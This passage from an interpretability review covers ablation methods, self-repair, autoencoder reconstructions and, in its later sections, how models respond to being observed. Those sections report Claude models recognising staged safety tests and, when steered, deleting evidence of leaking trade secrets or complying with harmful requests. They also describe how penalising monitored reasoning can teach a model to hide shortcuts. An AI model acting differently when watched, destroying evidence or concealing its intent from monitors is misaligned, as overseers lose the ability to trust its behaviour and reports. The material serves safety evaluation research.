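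The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, and Mishra and colleagues note that it doesn't cover the limited precision of real computers. Rounding can erase a weak enough steering vector, leaving the same activations that the prompt produces without steering. It can also prevent an ordinary run from reproducing its own activations exactly when the batch size changes. Mishra and colleagues found no matches in a model with much lower numerical precision either, but that result is for strong steering vectors.

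Researchers therefore need to measure how far an altered activation is from natural ones, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work. The result depends on the measure of distance. Besides the earth mover's distance, Grant and colleagues tried the activation's distance from a flat surface fitted through its natural neighbours, how closely a weighted average of those neighbours can match it, and how densely natural activations are packed around it.

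Even a good distance measure can fail to show whether a patch works through a unit that natural inputs use. In the three-unit network, both patched activations are the same distance from the nearest natural activation, about 0.87, whether the researcher compares them with class A, class B or both. One flips the decision through a unit that natural inputs use, and the other through a unit that no natural input activates. The researcher can tell them apart only by looking at which units became active.

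## Removing a component: replacement values and self-repair

Ablation tests how a model performs without one of its components. A network can't run with missing values, so the researcher must supply a replacement, which the later layers then respond to. A badly chosen replacement causes extra damage, which makes the component look more important than it is. The later layers can also compensate for the loss, which makes the component look less important than it is. "Floor" here means the least damage a researcher can cause while removing all the information that a component carries about the input.

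### What to put in the component's place

Researchers have tried at least six replacements, and each answers a different question:

| Method | What it inserts | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What if the component added nothing? |
| Mean | The component's average over a dataset | What if it never varied? |
| Resample | Its value on another, randomly chosen input | What if it described some other input? |
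| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched prompt | What does the difference between the prompts contribute? |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the output least | How well could the model do without its information? |
| Peak | Its most common value | What if it stayed in its usual state? |

The choice of replacement value can reverse which component looks more important. Suppose a network adds two components. The first is 9.9 or 10.1, depending on the input, and the second is −1 or 1. Setting the first to zero moves the output by about 10, and setting the second to zero moves it by 1, so the first looks ten times as important. Replacing each component with its average instead moves the output by 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second, so the second looks more important. Both results are correct, because the first component supplies a large constant and the second supplies most of the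 information about the input.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared most of these methods on the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 Small. They ablated each of the model's 156 attention heads and MLPs, and ranked them by damage, meaning how far the model's predictions moved. The table compares each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which swapped the names in the prompt for random ones. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column gives the damage from optimal ablation as a percentage of each method's damage, for the median component.

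| Method | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Optimal damage as share of this method's (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1 |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0 |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9 |

A correlation of 0.590 means that zero ablation ranks many components differently. Counterfactual ablation isn't ground truth either, since a value from a matched prompt still carries whatever the two prompts share. But it is less likely than the other methods to give later layers contradictory information.

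### The least damaging replacement

Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the component's information. Spoofing is the effect of false information in the replacement value. This false information may lead the model to treat the input as a different one, or put the model in a state it never reached in training.

In their example, the right answer is A for one input and B for the other, and the model depends entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. A model that had simply lost this information should give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite. The infinite loss is a poor measure of how much the information was worth.

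Optimal ablation keeps spoofing as low as a constant can. It replaces the component's value with

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(M(X, a),\ M(X))\big]$$

where $M(X)$ is the model's ordinary prediction, $M(X, a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. No replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement does the average of the damage that its possible values would do as constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Optimal ablation therefore gives a floor in the literal sense, for one component, one task and one measure of damage.

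The mean can be far from this optimum. Suppose an activation is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the next step squares it. The result is always 1, so the network doesn't use the activation's sign. Replacing the activation with its mean, 0, changes the result from 1 to 0. Replacing it with 1 leaves the result unchanged, which correctly shows that the information is unused.

Li and Janson found that, for the median component, the inserted value caused about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation. The choice of replacement value also affects where researchers think a model retrieves facts. In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson hid the subject of prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and then restored the original output of five attention layers at a time. When they hid the subject with random noise, the best group of layers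 recovered 20.2% of the lost probability of the right answer, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. With an optimal constant, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%. The noise had made the difference between important and unimportant layers look much smaller.

Peak ablation is a cheaper attempt at a harmless value. If a neuron outputs 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 10 on the tenth, its mean is 1, which it never outputs, and its peak is 0. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, ablated randomly chosen attention neurons and measured how often the model still predicted the right token:

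| Model | Intact (%) | Neurons ablated (%) | Peak (%) | Mean (%) | Zero (%) | Best resampling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 50 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 50 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 50 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 24.8 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 90 | 6.4 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 7.6 |

Peak ablation usually did the least damage, but not when RoBERTa was heavily ablated. Some of the gaps between the first three methods are no larger than the variation between runs. Resampling did badly partly because its replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or unrelated generated text, which is harsher than using similar prompts.

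Even the floor from optimal ablation is an imperfect measure of what a component does. Li and Janson acknowledge that the best constant may bring in a mechanism the model didn't previously use for the task. GPT-2 Small has several such spare mechanisms for the task with Mary and John, although Li and Janson think a model is unlikely to have many for a complex task, because they would waste capacity.

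### Direct and total effects

Each component at the last token adds something to the residual stream, and the model turns the sum into logits. A component's direct effect is what its own contribution does to a logit while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect also includes what happens when later components respond to the change. If $Y$ is the logit, $z'$ is the replacement value and $m$ stands for the ordinary values of all the other components, then

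$$\text{direct} = Y(z', m) - Y, \qquad \text{total} = Y(z') - Y$$

and the difference between them, total minus direct, is the compensation. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit of the right answer, a later component adds 1, and the rest of the network adds 4:

| | Head | Later component | Rest | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Head removed, others frozen | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
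| Head removed, others free to change | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The direct effect of removing the head is −5 and the total effect is −2, so the later component compensates for 3 of the 5. A researcher who only ablated the head would think the head contributed 2.

Compensation of 3 could also occur without any component taking over the head's role. If the later component normally subtracts 3 from the same logit but subtracts nothing once the head is removed, the total effect is again −2. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) call this second pattern erasure in *The Hydra Effect*. They found both patterns in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla.

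McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner plays, and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this to attention layer 18, attention layer 20 added more to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Late MLPs, which ordinarily lower that logit, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical serpent that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

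One earlier explanation for self-repair was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backup components. But DeepMind trained this model without dropout and it still self-repairs, so dropout can't be the general cause.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

Researchers know most about self-repair in the task with Mary and John. Kevin Wang and colleagues found three attention heads in GPT-2 Small, called name movers, that copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads that copy it when the name movers are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backups compensate. In the intact model, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 2.57. Removing all three name movers lowered this gap only to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

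To check that the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again and held the backups at their ordinary outputs. This lowered performance by a further 0.57, only about half the 1.11 increase in the backups' contribution, so other parts of the network may have compensated for the frozen backups.

Ordinary measurements can miss a backup. Suppose a primary component has the value $a = 1$ and its backup computes $\max(0,\ 0.5 - a)$. The backup outputs 0, its response to a small change in $a$ is 0, and removing it changes nothing. A component with no function would give the same three results. But setting $a$ to 0 makes the backup output 0.5. Gong and colleagues therefore rank components by how much the effect of ablating them grows after the primary components are removed. In GPT-2 Small, this ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score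 of 0.941, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

### Normalisation and later neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested for self-repair on ordinary text by removing single attention heads from models including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. They found it in many later heads, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, later components more than compensated for the missing head, so the model did better without it.

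Part of the compensation came from a step that most researchers treat as a technicality. Before a model converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$, and every other contribution grows. If nothing else changes, the logit moves by

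$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

If the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by $0.51 - 0.2 = 0.31$ instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets almost two-fifths of the loss, even though no other component has changed what it adds to the stream.

On average, this rescaling amounted to roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head mattered most. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values. They also describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The replacement value matters too. Removing one head in Pythia-160M shortened the stream on 91% of the tokens where that head mattered most with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For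 another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping, and rescaling was the only possible cause.

Most of the remaining self-repair came from later attention heads and MLPs. Within the last MLP, a few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the most helpful of 11,008 neurons made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons were examples of erasure, because they lowered the right token's logit less after the ablation than before. The neurons involved varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

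### Counterweights in newer models

When something is missing, later components might switch on to compensate, or they might have been responding in proportion all along. A single ablation can't distinguish between these because it shows the response at only one strength. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tests this by varying the ablation strength in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

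They asked each model whether a statement was true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried 53–57% of the verdict. They then moved those neurons' activations in steps from their value on one statement towards their value on its partner. They call the position on this path the dose, $\lambda$. It is 1 in the ordinary run, 0 halfway and −1 at the partner's value. For a neuron that is $a$ on the statement and $a'$ on its partner, inserting any value $v$ amounts to a dose of

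$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

If a neuron is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, then $m = 2$ and zero ablation gives $\lambda = 4/(-2) = -2$. Setting the neuron to zero pushes it further towards "false" than the false statement does, rather than removing its signal. Mean ablation can overshoot too. If the dataset average is 2 but the neuron is 3.2 on the true statement and 2.8 on the false one, then $\lambda = -5$.

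Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions supported the verdict at each dose, and fitted a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ differed reliably from zero for 68 of the directions. It was negative for 52, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, and positive for 16, which passed the signal on. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. A component that stayed idle until the signal was gone would have given a bent line. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the counterweights already oppose the signal in the intact model and that ablation releases this opposition. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because they chose directions linked to words such as "true" and "wrong".

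But a negative slope doesn't always mean opposition. With $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.5$, a component contributes 0.5 in the ordinary run and 1 when the signal is gone, at a dose of 0. It supports the verdict throughout, as a backup would, but counts as a counterweight. Ahmad and colleagues also found that seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 Small's name task follow such a line, all with negative slopes. This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' measurements, in which the backups already made a positive direct contribution before the name movers were removed.

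Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. The difference from the earlier 30% may be partly due to the type of intervention. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, whereas swapping a neuron's value for its partner's may not.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both patterns together when it removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one after another. As the contribution of the remaining retrieval heads fell, backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copying did so less, until almost no suppression remained by the tenth removal. When the study removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to the backup heads, the backup heads barely changed, so the loss of that input alone doesn't explain their larger contribution.

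### An artefact or a redundant network

Self-repair could be an artefact of ablation, which puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Rescaling, for example, compensates for the ablated component through arithmetic alone, and Rushing and Nanda warn that more of the effect may have similar explanations. Alternatively, the network may contain several components that can do the same job. Rushing and Nanda connect this reading to the idea that each layer refines a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. A later head would then copy the name only if an earlier head had not already done so.

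If self-repair is an artefact of an unnatural state, it should appear after any disturbance of similar size and mostly vanish when researchers hold the normalisation fixed. Gong and colleagues tested both predictions in GPT-2 Small. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage and output change caused by removal. Removing these sets didn't expose the backups. The score for finding them fell from about 0.94 with the name movers removed to 0.40, which is no better than guessing. When the researchers froze the normalisation, the known backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the growth of other heads mostly disappeared.

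Rushing and Nanda also saw the backups copying names on some ordinary text, without any ablation. Ahmad and colleagues' lines hold between the values a neuron takes on two real statements, so triggering the response doesn't require an extreme value. The value may still be unnatural in combination with the rest of the state.

This is good evidence that the redundancy is real for the name task, but the evidence for other tasks is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with direct measurements of repair in twelve further cases and found a positive relationship in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight models other than GPT-2, the heads they selected completed a partial account of the model's behaviour better than random heads. The selected heads also did better than the model's next most relevant heads, a stricter control, in five of the eight models.

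Even when redundancy is real, training did not necessarily produce it for repair. Models don't lose heads in ordinary use, so backup components would be wasted. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components, which would reward a network for having backups. A component that acts as a counterweight to others needs no such explanation, because it has the same effect whether or not anything is ablated.

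A small total effect doesn't show that a component does little. Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair is less of a problem for researchers who only want to know which components belong to a mechanism than for those who want the exact size of an effect. Repair is usually incomplete, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate leaves them near the top of the ranking. Researchers are more likely to misclassify borderline components.

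### Replacing an activation with its reconstruction

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction is meant to preserve an activation, so inserting it should do much less damage than removing a component. In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared inserting reconstructions into GPT-2 Small's residual stream with inserting random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological because their size alone didn't explain the damage.

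Lee and Heimersheim found that much of the gap between reconstruction errors and random errors came from the kind of random error used. Random errors point equally in all directions, but natural activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If activations vary by 10 in their first number and by 0.1 in their second, the model probably responds more to the first, so an error of length 1 does more harm in the first than in the second. Lee and Heimersheim therefore moved activations along the difference between two other activations, either real or artificial with the same pattern of variation. These changes affected the predictions about as much as reconstruction errors of the same length did. The match was close in layer 6 but varied in other layers, so the better baseline doesn't explain the whole gap.

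This result helps explain an autoencoder's errors, but they are not harmless, because they fall in directions the model is sensitive to. They are also far from random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger autoencoders mostly do poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. The study suggests that the unpredictable part may be error that the autoencoder itself introduces, rather than features it hasn't learned yet.

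Researchers can also train the autoencoder to preserve the model's predictions, either in addition to the activation or instead of it. Lee and Heimersheim tested two such versions. The reconstructions were farther from the original activations but changed the predictions little. When they extended the errors, the effect on predictions stayed small up to a distance of about 50 and then rose sharply, which resembles the edge of a plateau. One version also has to match the activations in later layers, which makes the model less likely to reach the right output by a different path.

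Nobody seems to have repeated the equal-length comparison on the newest autoencoders, so it isn't known whether that gap persists. Reconstructions still lose information that models use. In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026), a system for spotting defects in images scored 0.8724 with its own activations and 0.8368 with reconstructions of them, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The study didn't compare this drop with the drop caused by a random error of the same length.

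Better reconstruction wouldn't show that the features are right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features. Three recent autoencoder designs each explained about 67% of the variation in the data, which researchers might consider fairly good, but they recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found three. An older design, TopK, found 99.9% of the features in the same test, but only 43% when some features were more common than others.

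Researchers who want to change one feature can avoid the damage from substitution by adding back the reconstruction error. If the activation is $(3, 5)$ and the reconstruction is $(2.8, 5.3)$, the error is $(0.2, -0.3)$. They change the feature in the reconstruction and then add the error. If they leave the feature unchanged, the model receives exactly $(3, 5)$. The defect study did this in its main experiments. However, if the error contains part of the concept they want to remove, the model still receives that part.

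## When the model responds to being observed

The distortions described so far could affect any network, including one that only sorts photographs of cats and dogs. A language model might also respond to being studied, since it has learned from text about experiments, safety tests and AI. "Floor" here means the weakest observation that a model can respond to, and it depends on how the observation reaches the model. Researchers may change the model's activations in a way that it can report, its prompt may look like a test, or developers may use their measurements to train it further.

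### Can a model report a change to its activations?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026, first released in 2025) tested whether Claude models can tell when a researcher has added something to their activations. Lindsey chose 50 random words and made a vector for each. The vector for "dust" was the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about dust", minus the average activation for the same request about other words. Lindsey then told the model in a prompt that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. In the injection trials, Lindsey multiplied a vector by a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream from just before the question until the end of the reply. Lindsey added nothing in the control trials.

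To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought, name the right concept, report the detection before writing the word itself, and stay coherent. The order matters because a steered model can also infer the injection from its own output. In one failed trial, Claude was denying any injection when it wrote the word "amphitheaters", and it reported an injection only after that.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. It gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, and neither did the other released Claude models. With zero in 100, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%.

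When injections were weak, Claude usually denied detecting anything. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, and about equally well. With stronger injections, Claude talked about the concept instead of reporting a thought about it. For example, it described a speck of dust when the concept was dust, and an injection of "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". At even higher strengths, the output was often garbled. The best strengths therefore covered a narrow range, and even there Claude missed most injections. It also failed to report some concepts at strengths that were enough for others.

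A model's denial isn't evidence that an injection was too small to matter. When researchers injected the vector for "ocean", Claude denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed, which suggests that the injection still affected its answer.

In most interpretability experiments, nobody tells the model that an injection is possible. When Lindsey asked Claude only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the injections raised the rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but only two answers suggested that Claude had detected the injected concept. Its ability to report an injection therefore seems to depend heavily on the question.

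An intervention can also change a model's account of what it did earlier. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and then asked about it. Claude called it an accident. When Lindsey also added a "bread" vector to the activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Anyone who steers a model and then asks it for its reasons could get an answer that the steering produced.

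### Detection or a general disturbance

Naming the right concept is weaker evidence of detection than it seems. As Lindsey points out, steered models tend to talk about the concept anyway, so once Claude has said "yes", the right word is likely to follow. The main evidence for detection is therefore the "yes", but an injection could produce a "yes" without being detected, by making the model more agreeable or less certain of its answers.

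Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which Claude normally answers "no". The share of "yes" answers didn't rise. *Introspection or entropy?*, a post that re-examines the experiment in models with public weights, returns to the question of uncertainty. Entropy is a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. If "no" has a logit that is $g$ higher than the logit of "yes", and these are the only two answers, then

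$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{g}}$$

With $g = 5$, the model outputs "yes" 0.7% of the time, so 100 control trials could easily contain no false alarms. If an injection halves every logit, $g$ falls to 2.5 and the rate of "yes" rises to 7.6%. But for an unrelated question with $g = 10$, the same injection raises the rate only from 0.005% to 0.7%, which a small experiment would probably miss. Lindsey's control therefore rules out this explanation only if the answers to the unrelated questions were about as easy to flip as the answer to the question about injected thoughts.

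Other vectors gave mixed evidence. Random vectors produced no reports until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then only in 9 of 100 trials. This suggests Claude wasn't responding to just any disturbance, although language models are generally less sensitive to random directions than to concept directions. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at strength 4, but the words Claude named for them, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no obvious pattern. Lindsey suspects Claude made up these words, but says it may still have detected something unusual.

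The best evidence for detection comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Lindsey co-authored. The researchers found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts, and concluded that no single linear confound explains the effect. In their main prompt, they told the model that half of the trials were controls, so the wording doesn't favour "yes". Detection was strongest when the model answered in the assistant role it learned in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. This fits Lindsey's results for models without post-training, which gave many false alarms and did no better on injection trials than on controls.

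Post-training can also teach a model to deny that it detects anything. The researcher vgel injected the concept "cat" into a small Qwen model only while the model was building its stored record of the earlier tokens, so any sign of the injection in the answer would have to come from that record. When asked directly, the model denied detecting anything, which vgel attributes to training that had taught the model it couldn't introspect. By contrast, *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to report brief injections, and the model then correctly reported "volcano", a concept that wasn't in that training.

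The weakest injection that a model will report therefore depends on the concept, the layer, the question and the training, even within a single architecture.

### Recognising a test from the prompt

A model can respond to being tested even when nobody touches its activations, because the prompt may contain clues that it is a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports safety tests of the models, gives an example. Mythos 5 found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner, due to be dispensed automatically with no pharmacist on duty. In its written reasoning, it called this "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour for the test would be. The test can't show whether it would have acted the same way in a real pharmacy.

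Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested is an unreliable way to find out. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that the question itself suggests a test and proposes reading the model's activations instead. Anthropic similarly notes that its own follow-up questions give Mythos 5 a reason to look for signs of a test that it may not have considered before.

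Reading activations avoids this problem, but different methods of reading them give different results. Anthropic compared three measures of test recognition in Mythos 5: probes, descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, and the model's own ratings when asked afterwards. All three gave higher scores to staged tests than to ordinary use, and to more suspicious scenarios. But their scores for individual transcripts were only weakly correlated. The probes scored tests that Anthropic built from employees' real coding sessions much like ordinary use, while the descriptions and ratings still distinguished the two. The measures may be detecting different kinds of recognition, or some of them may be wrong.

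For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a model describe the activation just before each reply. After removing scenarios that mentioned testing, the researchers found signs that Mythos Preview recognized a test in 7.6% of its turns, and in most of these it hadn't mentioned one. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In ordinary use within the company, they found such signs in only 7 of about 2,700 turns, so the describing model doesn't simply produce them everywhere. But ordinary coding involves much lower stakes than the staged scenarios, and Anthropic acknowledges that real high-stakes situations might produce more of these descriptions.

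A test can become useless if the model recognises it as a test. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that it withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's responses often included comments that the scenarios looked like tests, so the company didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations.

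Making prompts more realistic may help only up to a point. A test in which an AI discovers notes on how to escape from its computer will look suspicious however well the researchers write it. A real discovery of this kind might look just as suspicious to the model, in which case recognizing the test would do no harm. Anthropic can't check this because it has no comparable collection of real high-stakes transcripts.

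### Steering against recognition

Researchers can try to suppress a model's internal recognition that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes such an experiment with 100 staged prompts, each giving Claude an opportunity to do something unethical, often for its own benefit. Claude said the situation looked like a test in over 80% of cases and never took the unethical action.

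The researchers then steered Claude away from 14 directions, one at a time, at every token. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of sentences. For one of them, they subtracted Claude's activation for "The following is a real scenario" from its activation for "The following is a fictional scenario".

Suppressing any of the 14 made Claude mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also led Claude to act unethically, usually in 5% of cases or fewer and at most in 8–9%. In one scenario, company emails revealed that Claude had been sharing trade secrets and that an audit was coming. Claude normally refused to delete the evidence. When the researchers steered it away from "testing" and towards "conversation", it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

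Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models, with fewer directions and different controls:

| Model | Directions suppressed | Control directions | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 10 autoencoder features, 4 differences between sentences | 10 random autoencoder features | Unethical actions rose from 0% to at most 8–9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Recognising a test, being monitored, acting differently when observed | Neutral pairs, such as a train arriving or leaving | Moderate rise in misaligned behaviour, mostly helping users with harmful requests |
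| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Testing or conversation, being monitored, acting differently when observed | 5 neutral pairs | Modest rise in several kinds of misaligned behaviour |

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic steered an early version of the model at a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average length of an activation in the middle layer. Much stronger steering would have produced degenerate text. Even the most deceptive transcript scored only 4 out of 10 for deception, and steering had little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used a strength of 0.01, which barely reduced quality, and still found a modest effect.

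The effect also appears in models other than Claude. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering open-weight models to change their test awareness also changed how often they complied with harmful requests.

### Could the steering itself explain the change?

The experiments are meant to show how a model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, but the intervention they use may have changed something other than the model's recognition of the test.

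Steering may simply have damaged the model. In the evidence-deletion scenario, Claude deleted the files without any of the reasoning that usually accompanies its misbehaviour. Anthropic suggests that steering may have degraded its reasoning, or put it into a mode where it took every available action without considering the ethics. The random features are evidence against general damage, since suppressing them never led to an unethical action. However, the researchers matched their size only to the ten autoencoder features. The four vectors made from sentences had various lengths, so the control is weaker evidence about them.

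A vector can also carry something besides test recognition. Anthropic cites work by Aranguri and Bloom, who found that steering from "testing" towards "conversation" may also make the model more friendly and conversational. Suppose the vector is $v = t - f$, where $t$ is test recognition and $f$ is friendliness. Steering against it gives

$$h - \alpha v = h - \alpha t + \alpha f$$

The model becomes somewhat less able to recognise tests and somewhat friendlier, and a friendlier model may be more willing to comply with a harmful request. The sentences about trains can't be used to detect this problem because they contain neither $t$ nor $f$. A more informative control would make the model friendlier without affecting whether it recognises tests.

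Differences between the test sets somewhat support the explanation that recognising a test affects the model's behaviour. In scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned a test, and suppressing recognition raised misaligned actions from zero to a few percent. In scenarios about financial crime, it mentioned a test only 10% of the time, and misaligned actions stayed at zero. If steering had simply removed the model's restraints on misbehaviour, misaligned actions should have risen in both sets. However, the research set contained only 50 prompts, so a few percent means one or a few cases.

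Anthropic also collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more often, and measured four of the features without steering the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. This correlation can't be a side effect of an intervention, but it doesn't show that the features influenced the behaviour, and they explained only a small part of the variation.

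Better evidence could come from models whose behaviour in and out of tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* mentions several models that Hua trained to act differently when tested. Researchers can check whether steering such a model restores the behaviour it shows outside tests, which they can't do with Claude.

Mishra and colleagues cite the Sonnet 4.5 experiment in arguing that steering may produce behaviour that no prompt can. Their proof sets too strict a standard, since even negligible steering fails it, but their caution applies here because developers want to know how Claude would act in a real situation, which reaches the model as a prompt. The 8–9% came from the most effective vectors, at strengths the researchers had tuned to produce visible effects. It isn't an estimate of how often Claude would misbehave in real use, and the true rate could be lower or higher.

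The experiments do show that something in these directions helps to prevent misbehaviour in staged tests. Anthropic notes that this needn't involve strategic deception, because recognising a test might remind Claude of its ethical principles. Recognition doesn't always lead to good behaviour. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, researchers used a natural language autoencoder to examine transcripts flagged by their monitoring. In some, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model believed it was in a test, and it behaved well. In others, they suggested that it also saw the test was about refusing, but it complied with the request anyway.

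### When a measurement becomes part of training

A measurement that doesn't disturb a run can still change the model later if developers use the result to adjust the model's weights. For example, a model might sometimes take shortcuts in its tasks and often mention them in its written reasoning. Its developers might use a monitor to read that reasoning and penalise the model for every shortcut the monitor finds.

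This penalty can reward the wrong change. If the monitor sees only the shortcuts that the model mentions, then

$$\text{rate seen} = P(\text{shortcut}) \times P(\text{mention} \mid \text{shortcut})$$

Suppose the model takes a shortcut in 50% of tasks and mentions 80% of those shortcuts, so the monitor detects shortcuts in 40% of tasks. Training could reduce the detected rate to 8% by making the model take shortcuts in only 10% of tasks, or by making it mention only 16% of its shortcuts while still taking them in 50% of tasks. The penalty is the same in both cases, so it doesn't favour the outcome the developers want.

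*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* cites earlier research showing that optimising a model's reasoning may not prevent misbehaviour and may lead the model to hide its intent.

The research on written reasoning doesn't directly show what would happen with a probe, because written reasoning is text the model produces before its answer, not an internal activation. But training a model against a probe carries a similar risk, because the probe's score can improve while the property it was supposed to detect remains.

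Ordinary grading can affect a model in a related way. Many training tasks end with a score from an automatic grader, and Anthropic found that internal signs of being graded became more common in Mythos 5 during training. When the researchers steered against these signs in the coding tasks where the grader was easiest to exploit, the model showed less of three habits in how it presented its work to users, and the grader gave it lower scores for behaviour. The researchers noticed little change in the solutions themselves, though they didn't measure this.

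They also tried the gentler method of rewriting the training prompts to look more like real use. The same habits became less common and the scores fell, but the signs of being graded declined only modestly, so something else in the prompts must have contributed to the habits. A researcher who had only steered the model might have attributed the habits entirely to its awareness of the grader.

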